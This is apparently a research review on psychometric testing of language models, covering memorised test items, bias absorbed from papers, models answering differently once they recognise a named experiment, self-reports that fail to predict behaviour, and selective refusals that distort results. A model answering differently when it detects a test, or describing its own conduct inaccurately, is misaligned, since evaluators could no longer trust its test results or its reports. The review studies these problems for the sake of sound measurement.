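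Later models stopped making such mistakes, and memory of the published answers does not seem to be the main reason. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave models an established four-item reflection test and a newly assembled one. Each model answered as hundreds of real or invented people, whose descriptions included how reflective they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 15,000 answers across both tests, all correct, even when playing an unreflective person. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting wrong answer in 2,400. The new test does not fully rule out memory, since some of its puzzles may circulate online, but no human results for it were public when the models were trained.

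Some other models did make the tempting mistakes when playing unreflective people. Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 33 percent of its answers on the established test and 26 percent on the new one. In a smaller comparison, switching off its reasoning cut the rate across both tests from 17 percent to 2 percent. The model may have used its reasoning to work out which mistake the character would make, because mistakes caused by haste should have become more common with reasoning off.

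The correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.36 in people but at least 0.88 in the three models whose scores varied. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models answered all the items using one general approach to reflection tests. New wording therefore stops a model from reusing an answer, but not from recognising the kind of puzzle and the mistake people usually make.

Memory has a clearer effect on riddles. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9 percent of the originals but only 50.7 percent of the altered versions.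 A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered versions.

The researchers then gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models with the best recall also solved the most originals, possibly because stronger models are better at both. But the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General ability does not explain this pattern.

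None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change but does not always do so. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) simplified famous puzzles in a similar way, and even reasoning models gave the original solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the researchers also moved the simplified puzzle to a different setting, so the familiar wording was at least part of the problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same contrast in eleven models, which were nearly perfect on 25 logic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 variations of them.

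Memorised items can lower a score as well as raise it. If the familiar riddle about a cowboy and his horse Friday is changed so that he leaves on Monday, a model that still brings up the horse's name has ignored a fact that changes the answer. In a test of open-mindedness, this would look like a refusal to reconsider, although the model may have no general tendency to ignore new facts. An experimenter can check by making the same kind of change to an unfamiliar problem.

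### Reading about a bias

Published findings describe how people behave, including their mistakes. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, examined whether a model adopts a bias after reading about it. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, which researchers express as a number, λ. A person with a λ of 1 weighs gains and losses equally, while one with a λ of 2 would need a chance of winning at least $10 to accept an equal chance of losing $5.

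Two older models, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, read the abstract of one of three reviews of the human evidence and then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss lotteries. The reviews estimated people's λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's choices implied a λ of 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest estimate, 1.04 after the one with the lowest, and 1.09 without any abstract. Qwen changed much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. A model with a λ of 1.79 counts a possible $5 loss as about $9, so it declines a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, even though that lottery is worth 50 cents on average.

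This does not show that GPT-4o acquired a bias. The prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, and it may have taken this as an instruction to choose as the people in the review did. Another experiment avoids this objection by leaving out that instruction. The models read about an invented study and then made their own choices. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the study's participants were loss-averse and about 0.94 when they preferred to gamble. GPT-4o changed in the same direction, but less.

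Changing the invented study's size from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference. A model using such a study as evidence about what most people prefer should usually give more weight to a larger sample. The models seem to have copied the reported behaviour without considering how well the study supported it, which is itself a weakness in evaluating evidence.

In all these experiments, the description of the bias was in the prompt. A paper in the prompt probably has much more influence than the same paper among billions of training documents. The results therefore show that exposure can create an apparent bias, but they don't show how often training does. This possibility matters for Kahan's gun-control experiment because many articles describe it. A model that plays a conservative and misreads the table may be reproducing the published result.

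### Do models answer differently when they recognise a test?

Some models already know the tests, but this depends on the model and on the effect being tested. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave models classic psychology experiments with and without naming the experiment. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after several other people have given the same wrong answer. Human participants go along with the group about 37 percent of the time.

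gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, went along with the group 83 percent of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, but never when the prompt presented it as routine. It sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's. When the task used strings of invented symbols instead of lines, naming the experiment raised conformity from 0 to 39 percent. Two Llama models hardly conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

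Naming the experiment had a similar effect on framing, the tendency to avoid risk when a choice is described as gains and accept it when the same choice is described as losses. gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the safe option until the prompt named the experiment, when it chose that option 99 percent of the time for gains and 38 percent for losses. The effect was even larger in an invented scenario, so the model was not just recalling the textbook result.

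Other effects did not appear even when the prompt named them. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, is just as famous, yet gpt-oss-120B showed practically none of it under any condition. Exposure to descriptions of a human bias is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce it.

The hint makes the results harder to interpret, because a model told that it is in a conformity experiment may take the name as a request to conform. Bose proposes testing this by giving the wrong name. If a model started to conform when the prompt called the task a study of some other effect, the name alone could not be the reason. Nobody has run this version yet. All the results except those on conformity come from a single model.

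A much larger comparison suggests that models rarely recognise less famous experiments. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning. Open-weight models could name the source paper in 0.11 percent of cases and proprietary models in 3.26 percent. Recognition did not seem to affect how closely their answers matched people's. On text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the other half's. If the models had simply memorised the results, they should have matched people more closely. However, a model can recognise that it is taking a psychological test without being able to name the paper.

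This weaker kind of recognition is probably enough to affect questionnaire scores, as it did with GPT-4's personality scores. Salecha and colleagues suggest that social desirability bias may be weaker for constructs that are less common in the training data or less open to moral judgement. Open-mindedness is probably less common in the training data but no less open to moral judgement, so AOT scores may well shift in the same way.

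### Which remedies work?

The usual remedy is to write a parallel form of the test. Lin considers a systematic difference between a model's results on equivalent versions a sign that the model is retrieving answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewrote 100 questions from a widely used knowledge test and found that the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 points on law and ethics.

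A lower score on the new version is evidence of contamination only if the two versions are equally difficult. In the comparison of reflection tests, people answered 72 percent of the established items correctly and 36 percent of the new ones. Many had seen the established items before, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the score on those items was still 60 percent, 24 points higher than on the new ones. If a model's accuracy fell by the same 24 points, the new items' difficulty could explain the whole drop. Researchers therefore need to give both versions to people and ask which items they have seen before. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) also argues for new items in human research, because people who know a puzzle no longer have to resist the tempting answer.

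Showing that two versions of a question are equivalent is harder when the question has no correct answer. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) compared the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several, with a version about a crashing aeroplane. Most models answered the two inconsistently. They may have memorised the usual response to the trolley problem, or treated the aeroplane as a different situation.

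Writing good new items takes work, and models have not been reliable at it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Only 22 of 128 met the requirements, which included not copying a known item. When the models reviewed their failures and tried again, most of the new failures were of the same type as before. When asked to find suitable trick questions outside the test, o4-mini chose the lily-pad puzzle, which is part of the test, wrote that it was not, and chose it again on the second attempt. The scoring was strict, since an item failed if any of three AI judges rejected it. Newer models may also do better.

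For reasoning tasks, a more dependable approach is to generate items by a fixed procedure, as Sadhu and colleagues did with their invented objects. Researchers can then produce a fresh set for every study, so publishing the procedure weakens the test less than publishing the items. A model could still learn to solve that type of problem, so a perfect score might eventually reflect practice instead of a general disposition.

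Researchers can also use material that appeared after a model's training ended. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends this but warns that outsiders cannot verify the cutoff date a company reports. Questions about future events are safer because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecast. These questions can test how a model revises a probability, but a self-report questionnaire has no answers that later events could reveal. Rewording the questionnaire's statements won't hide what they are about either, so researchers have to compare a model's self-reports with its behavior on tasks that give no sign of testing open-mindedness.

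## Whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour

Giving a model a questionnaire is easier than observing what it does, but the scores can substitute for observation only if they predict behaviour. Testing whether they do requires a separate measurement of behaviour, because reliability, factor structure and correlations between questionnaires are all calculated from questionnaire answers.

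The correlation between scores and behaviour doesn't have to be perfect, since it is far from perfect in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20, a level that explains 4 percent of the variation in that behaviour. A person's stated intention to do one particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47 on average, which explains about 22 percent.

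Behaviour can also mislead, because the same behaviour can have different causes. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) gives the example of someone who stays polite during a disagreement, perhaps out of humility or to avoid conflict. Similarly, a model that gives up its answer when a user objects may be open-minded or may just be deferring to the user, and a single task can't show which.

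### Personality scores and psychological tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 post-trained models, ranging from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, then did four tasks adapted from psychology.

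| Behaviour | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Pair names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of the preference for one group |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, half of them with invented names added, and state confidence twice | Match between confidence and accuracy, and between the two statements of confidence |
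| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user takes the opposite view | Whether the answer changes |

Human studies suggest how each trait should relate to each behaviour. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50 percent. Larger models did somewhat better. Among all associations, significant or not, 68 percent ran in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

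Assigning the models a personality changed their self-descriptions much more than their behaviour. Prompting them to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness, but changed their sycophancy only slightly and inconsistently. Prompting them to be self-regulated had no reliable effect on their risk-taking.

Much of this analysis compares a model with itself under different prompts, temperatures and repetitions. If GPT-4o always described itself as agreeable and always gave way to users, neither score would vary, so the analysis would find no relationship between them. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a model's self-description and behaviour change together than of whether a questionnaire can distinguish between models.

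Jung and colleagues did compare models with one another in the experiment that linked lower questionnaire scores for racism and sexism to more biased behaviour. For the racism test, they asked each model for housing advice 200 times, changing only whether the user was Black or white. The model chose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20, and the researchers rated each one on an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar indicators. The neighbourhoods chosen for white users scored 0.86 points higher than those chosen for Black users with the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, and 3.21 points higher with the largest. Larger models in a family tended to show more bias in their advice but less on the questionnaire.

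Differences in ability may explain part of this pattern. A small model that has learned little about Chicago can't steer anyone to its richer districts, and Gemma 3 1B showed almost no racial gap (0.01 points). A larger model has learned more about neighbourhoods and about which answers sound admirable.

The evidence on sexism is weaker because of how the researchers scored the reference letters. They counted words in several categories, including "communal" words that people associate with women. That list includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count but "his work" does not. Ordinary pronouns therefore make a model's letters look more stereotyped than they are.

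### Matching the statement to the situation

A questionnaire about extraversion might fail to predict behaviour in a card-turning task only because the task is too remote from its items. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this distance in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by building the tasks from the questionnaire statements. They began with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 they could turn into advice. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that upset people should do this.

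A model then turned each recommendation into 16 short requests for advice, each with one action that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every request, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three agreed tested the recommendation. When the researchers deliberately mismatched 100 requests and recommendations, the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent, which showed that the checkers were paying attention.

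The researchers asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario and told them to recommend one action in at most two sentences. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the replies by recommended action. To compare the replies with the models' self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of human respondents agreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious social norm.

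All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because agreement ratings and choices in deliberately difficult dilemmas are on different scales. The rankings are more informative, and models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. When a model agreed more strongly with one statement than another, it did not reliably follow that statement more often. The relationship between self-ratings and advice was even weaker when the researchers included the scenarios on which people agreed.

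A simple correction for modesty or boasting would not make models' self-descriptions reliable predictors of their behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in concrete scenarios. The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly under strong emotion, but on this trait models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Their behaviour also depended on whether they were making their own decisions, giving advice or carrying out tasks. Profiles of the same model in these three roles correlated at 0.76 on average and sometimes at only 0.37. A model could therefore advise a scientist to look for contrary evidence but fail to do so when running an analysis itself.

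### A questionnaire written for language models

Another possible explanation is that human questionnaires describe the wrong characteristics. Models may differ in consistent ways that words such as "extraverted" don't capture. Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about things that language models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and agreeing with users. It had 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. One of the statements on verbosity was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

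The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras treated the repetitions as repeated measurements of 25 models, not as 750 respondents. Factor analysis of the rated statements produced five factors, with 100 items in total. The factors were nearly identical in the two halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.930 to 0.974, which are excellent results by the usual internal standards for a questionnaire.

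To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models a chance to show the five characteristics. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model could give with or without strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses, and three AI judges rated all 2,500.

| Factor | What high scorers claim to do | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
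|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keep to the request and withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests and be cautious | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
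| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Poor ratings don't explain the low correlation, since people and AI judges broadly agreed on how the models behaved. For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

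Verbosity was a partial exception. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, which is 71 percent of the maximum possible correlation of about 0.56, given that the ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. But with only 25 models, the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12). It may instead reflect how often a model adds things nobody asked for, since it correlated at 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help.

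If unfamiliar human vocabulary were the whole problem, items about disclaimers and refusals should have predicted those behaviours much better than they did. Vocabulary may still matter, because Contreras did not claim that these items predict behaviour better or worse than human ones. The questionnaire format may also be a cause. Rated statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same characteristic ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so the models' self-descriptions depended on the form of the question.

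### Why AI judges can mislead

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to rate behaviour instead. Relying on AI ratings would have made Contreras's questionnaire look quite good at predicting responsiveness, because self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings. Their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.18.

Developers train the AI judges and the models in similar ways, so both may reflect the same standard of a good assistant. The judges would then rate a model highly if it describes itself according to that standard, whether or not people find it responsive. Checking that the three judges agree wouldn't reveal a bias they all share. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings remained after Contreras adjusted for length and formatting, so those don't explain the result.

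This explanation is tentative. If a single quality produced all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but 25 models are too few to rule out chance. The pattern also appeared on only one of the five factors.

The risk of using an AI judge depends on what it has to judge. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a model only to identify which of two actions a reply recommended, and its answers matched theirs on all 100 replies they checked. Deciding whether a model has treated an objection fairly requires much more interpretation. To measure open-mindedness, researchers should therefore either use problems with a known correct answer or compare the AI judges' ratings with people's.

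### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, most of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier experiment had been too demanding because it relied on broad traits and had the models answer the questionnaire and do the tasks in separate conversations. Their new experiment used items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes towards it, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control. These items name the action and the situation. For example, the researchers asked the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious.

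The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of behaviour. In one condition, the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation, but the model had no instruction to act consistently. In the other, the task began in a new conversation with no record of the questionnaire answers. The table shows the correlations for the item type that best fitted each task. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one condition matched its behaviour in the other.

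| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When models described themselves and did the tasks in the same conversation, their self-descriptions of honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour, close to the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour. Under the same conditions, the correlation for Big Five scores was at most 0.07, so specific questions predicted behaviour on these tasks much better.

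Models' questionnaire answers about sycophancy were no longer related to their behaviour when the task was moved to a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that has just written that it intends to resist social pressure tends to act accordingly. Models' sycophancy in the same conversation as the questionnaire was also unrelated to their sycophancy in a new one, which suggests that the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A chatbot's answer about whether it gives in to pressure may therefore be true only for the conversation in which it is asked.

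The result for honesty is more encouraging, because most of the correlation remained. The models' training may have caused both the self-reports and the behaviour. Of the four tasks, this one is the closest to weighing evidence, because it measured how models state and update their confidence. The researchers still call the result provisional, because the design did not allow one of their checks for response habits.

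The correlation for implicit bias also survived, but it was reversed, with models producing more stereotyped associations in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. A reversed correlation can still help predict behaviour, but only after someone has measured the behaviour and found the reversal.

Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the lost correlations. Each correlation compares a model with itself, so even a high one doesn't show that a questionnaire could identify the most honest of several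 models.

Changing how models are asked about their behaviour makes their self-reports only modestly more predictive. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct self-reports based on an abstract description of a situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. Asking models to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general, instead of the model itself, gave a correlation of 0.16. The models' answers therefore apparently reflected mostly information about assistants as a group, which can't distinguish one assistant from another.

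### Telling a model to be open-minded

One experiment on open-mindedness changed both questionnaire scores and behaviour. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a "belief box", a part of the prompt that lists the model's assigned beliefs and how strongly it holds them. The prompt also set the model's open-mindedness at a level from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave each model a personality questionnaire and 46 ethical cases from professional life, such as one about whether an insurance agent had acted in bad faith.

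In each case, the model started with the position that had won or lost an earlier debate and then read the argument for the other side. Models assigned higher levels changed their position more often and generally scored higher on the open-mindedness part of the questionnaire. The score of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose steadily from 3 to 56 out of 100, whereas Llama 3.3's rose from 30 to 77 at level 3 and then fell to 71. Bilgin and colleagues don't claim that this questionnaire, which covers a broader trait, is valid for language models.

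Following instructions is enough to explain the result. The researchers based their prompts on a rule for updating beliefs:

new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument,

where open-mindedness lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model holds a belief at strength 5 and meets a contrary argument with a force of −4. With an open-mindedness of 0.25, the belief falls to 4, and with an open-mindedness of 1 it falls to 1. A model that understands the instruction will change its position more at higher levels, and it can use the same instruction to choose its questionnaire answers. The two measures would then agree because of a shared line in the prompt, much as they agreed in Kocielnik and colleagues' shared conversations.

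Higher levels also made models more likely to abandon the winning position for the losing one, so the instruction seems to have made them easier to persuade in general, not more open-minded.

The models behaved differently even when given the same instruction. In a further experiment, all of them were told to have very high open-mindedness, began with the winning position and debated one opponent for four rounds. Phi-4 abandoned its position in 35 percent of debates, Llama 3.3 in 15 percent and GPT-4o-mini in none. These differences could reflect dispositions, or the models may interpret "very high open-mindedness" differently. In either case, the questionnaire did not predict them. Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini differed most in the debates but had similar questionnaire scores (56 and 53), while Llama 3.3 had the highest score (71).

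To test for a trait, researchers would have to remove the instruction and check whether the same models still responded more to sound arguments across different subjects.

### What this means for open-mindedness questionnaires

AOT questionnaires are even less directly about behaviour than the ones in these experiments, because most of their items state standards for good thinking. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) lists six items, including "A person should always consider new possibilities" and "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions". None of the six is about what the respondent does. The version in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* includes a first-person item, "I like to think that my actions are motivated by sound reasons", but it is about what the respondent likes to think rather than what they do.

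A model can endorse these standards and then ignore a contrary laboratory result without contradicting itself, because endorsing a standard is different from claiming to follow it. Contreras's items did ask models about their own habits, but most of the answers showed little relation to how people rated the models' behaviour. Treating an AOT score as a measure of conduct requires the further assumption that a model follows the standards it endorses. People often do so on ordinary reasoning problems, though not when they argue about their own convictions. There is hardly any evidence that models do.

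Testing whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour would take many models. In people, AOT-E scores correlate at 0.35 with results on the Cognitive Reflection Test. If AOT scores predicted how models treat evidence equally well, the standard formula implies that a study would need about 60 separate models for an 80 percent chance of detecting the relationship. Models' AOT scores may also be too similar to rank the models, and any differences may come from the general response tendency that affects many other questionnaires.

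Rewriting the questionnaire's items would probably help more than collecting more answers to the existing ones. A researcher could ask a model whether it intends to revise a diagnosis if a particular test comes back negative, rather than whether people should consider contrary evidence. The model would then diagnose the patient in a new conversation, sometimes receiving a sound objection and sometimes a worthless one. But once researchers have built enough of these cases to check the questionnaire, they can measure the model's behaviour directly. The questionnaire would be worth keeping only if it predicted behaviour in situations they had not tested.

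## Motivated-reasoning experiments repeated with models

Experiments on motivated reasoning measure people's behaviour directly instead of asking them to describe themselves. In the standard design, everyone sees the same evidence, and the experimenter changes only a cue that might make people prefer one conclusion. For example, one group might read a summary of an energy law and rate their support for it at 4.2 out of 7 on average. A second group reads the same summary, learns that their own party endorses the law, and averages 5.0. If the experimenter assigned people to the groups at random, the endorsement probably caused the difference.

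The endorsement may have swayed some people because they wanted to agree with their party, and others because they trusted the party to recognise a good law and so took its endorsement as a kind of evidence. The second possibility is a version of the prior-belief explanation of Kahan's results. Experimenters can make the two easier to tell apart by changing people's goals while giving everyone the same information, for instance by telling only some of them that they will have to justify their opinion later.

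Models make the comparison cleaner in one respect, because the same model can answer both versions of a question. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a model's answers and internal activity on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a particular option is correct. But a hint is also information, so a model that follows one may simply have trusted it.

### Four political studies

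In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American studies from 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 participants in total. They gave ten models the original texts and questions, without assigning the models an identity, and requested 3,574 responses from each model.

One of the studies, by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, asked people how strongly they supported a 2007 energy law. Some participants learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to make them think as party members. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy. A third group received neither instruction. Participants also read a summary of the law that named its supporters as the participant's own party, the other party, strong majorities of both parties or smaller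 groups in both, or named no supporters. Combining the three groups with the five versions of the summary gave 15 conditions. People who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while the accuracy instruction made no difference.

Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare people's and models' average answers across each study's conditions. The statistic is based on whether people and the model put each pair of conditions in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Where the original results were divided by party, the researchers used the Democrats' answers, because most models lean left.

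| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 | Too few answers | Too few answers | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Too few answers | Too few answers | Too few answers | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Too few answers | Too few answers | −0.20 | 0.03 |
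| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Too few answers | Too few answers | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.42 | Too few answers | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.30 | Too few answers | Too few answers | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.28 | Too few answers | Too few answers |

No model matched people consistently. The highest correlation, 0.53, means GPT-4o mini and people ordered about 76 percent of the pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Only three of the 22 correlations were statistically significant (GPT-4o mini and Mixtral on the energy law, and Qwen2.5-7B on drilling and immigration), and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

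For two of the studies, the researchers also checked the direction of change, classing each condition as a significant rise in support, a significant fall, or no significant change compared with the control condition. GPT-4o mini matched people in 9 of 14 comparisons on the energy law but only 4 of 24 on drilling and immigration. Across the models with enough answers, agreement ranged from 36 to 71 percent in the first study and from 17 to 54 percent in the second. These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, because a model whose opinion never changed would match people in every condition where their opinion didn't change significantly.

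The human averages are also imprecise. The energy study had 61 to 80 people in each condition. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average from 70 people would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points, enough to change the order of many conditions. Averages from one half of the participants would therefore have matched those from the other half imperfectly. *CogGym* measured this kind of limit on agreement, but Pate and colleagues did not, so it is unclear how high the correlations could have been. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, the models also supported both technologies almost unanimously in every condition, which left little variation to compare.

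Still, the results are poor enough to rule out using these models in place of human participants in such studies. The versions tested date from December 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B) to March 2026 (Mistral Small 4). Most are small or inexpensive models, and none was its developer's strongest, so the results may not apply to the most capable current models.

### Declining to answer

Pate and colleagues excluded a model from a comparison if more than 10 percent of its answers were missing in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, including all four for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to be included in all four studies. Empty cells in the table are missing data and shouldn't be read as evidence of impartiality.

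Whether models declined to answer also depended on the cues. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku often declined when the prompt asked it to justify a party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined when the prompt gave no instruction about justification. In the study of drilling and immigration, six models mostly declined in the control conditions, where they had no arguments to read.

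Selective refusals can create an apparent change of opinion. Suppose a model would answer 6 in half its runs and 3 in the other half, for an average of 4.5. If a cue makes it decline to answer whenever it would have said 3, the average rises to 6, although none of the remaining answers has changed. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate in each condition separately.

Asking five of the models to explain their reasoning before answering made them decline to answer much less often, but it did not make their opinions more like people's. It did make most of them more self-consistent. In two of the studies, respondents also rated the strength of the arguments for and against a policy. Across conditions, people's support for a policy correlated at 0.79 and 0.90 with the difference between those ratings. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and from 0.39 to 0.65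 when it explained its reasoning first.

A model whose opinion doesn't follow its own assessment of the arguments handles evidence badly, whether or not it has a motive. However, the human figures are not an ideal, because people who already like a policy may rate the arguments for it as stronger, which would also produce a high correlation.

### The same text from different authors

Another experiment found that telling models who wrote a text had a large effect on how they judged it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 percent under ten descriptions of the author, including no author, "a person", a person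 from France, China or the United States, and each of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and judge. All four models gave lower ratings when the statements were attributed to "a person from China." DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed, showed the largest drop, 6 points on average. On international politics, ratings fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, 5 for Mistral and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

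Some individual ratings fell to 0 when the stated author changed. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 percent when the author was described as being from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public health care fell from 95 percent to 0 when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the statement did not fit the American system.

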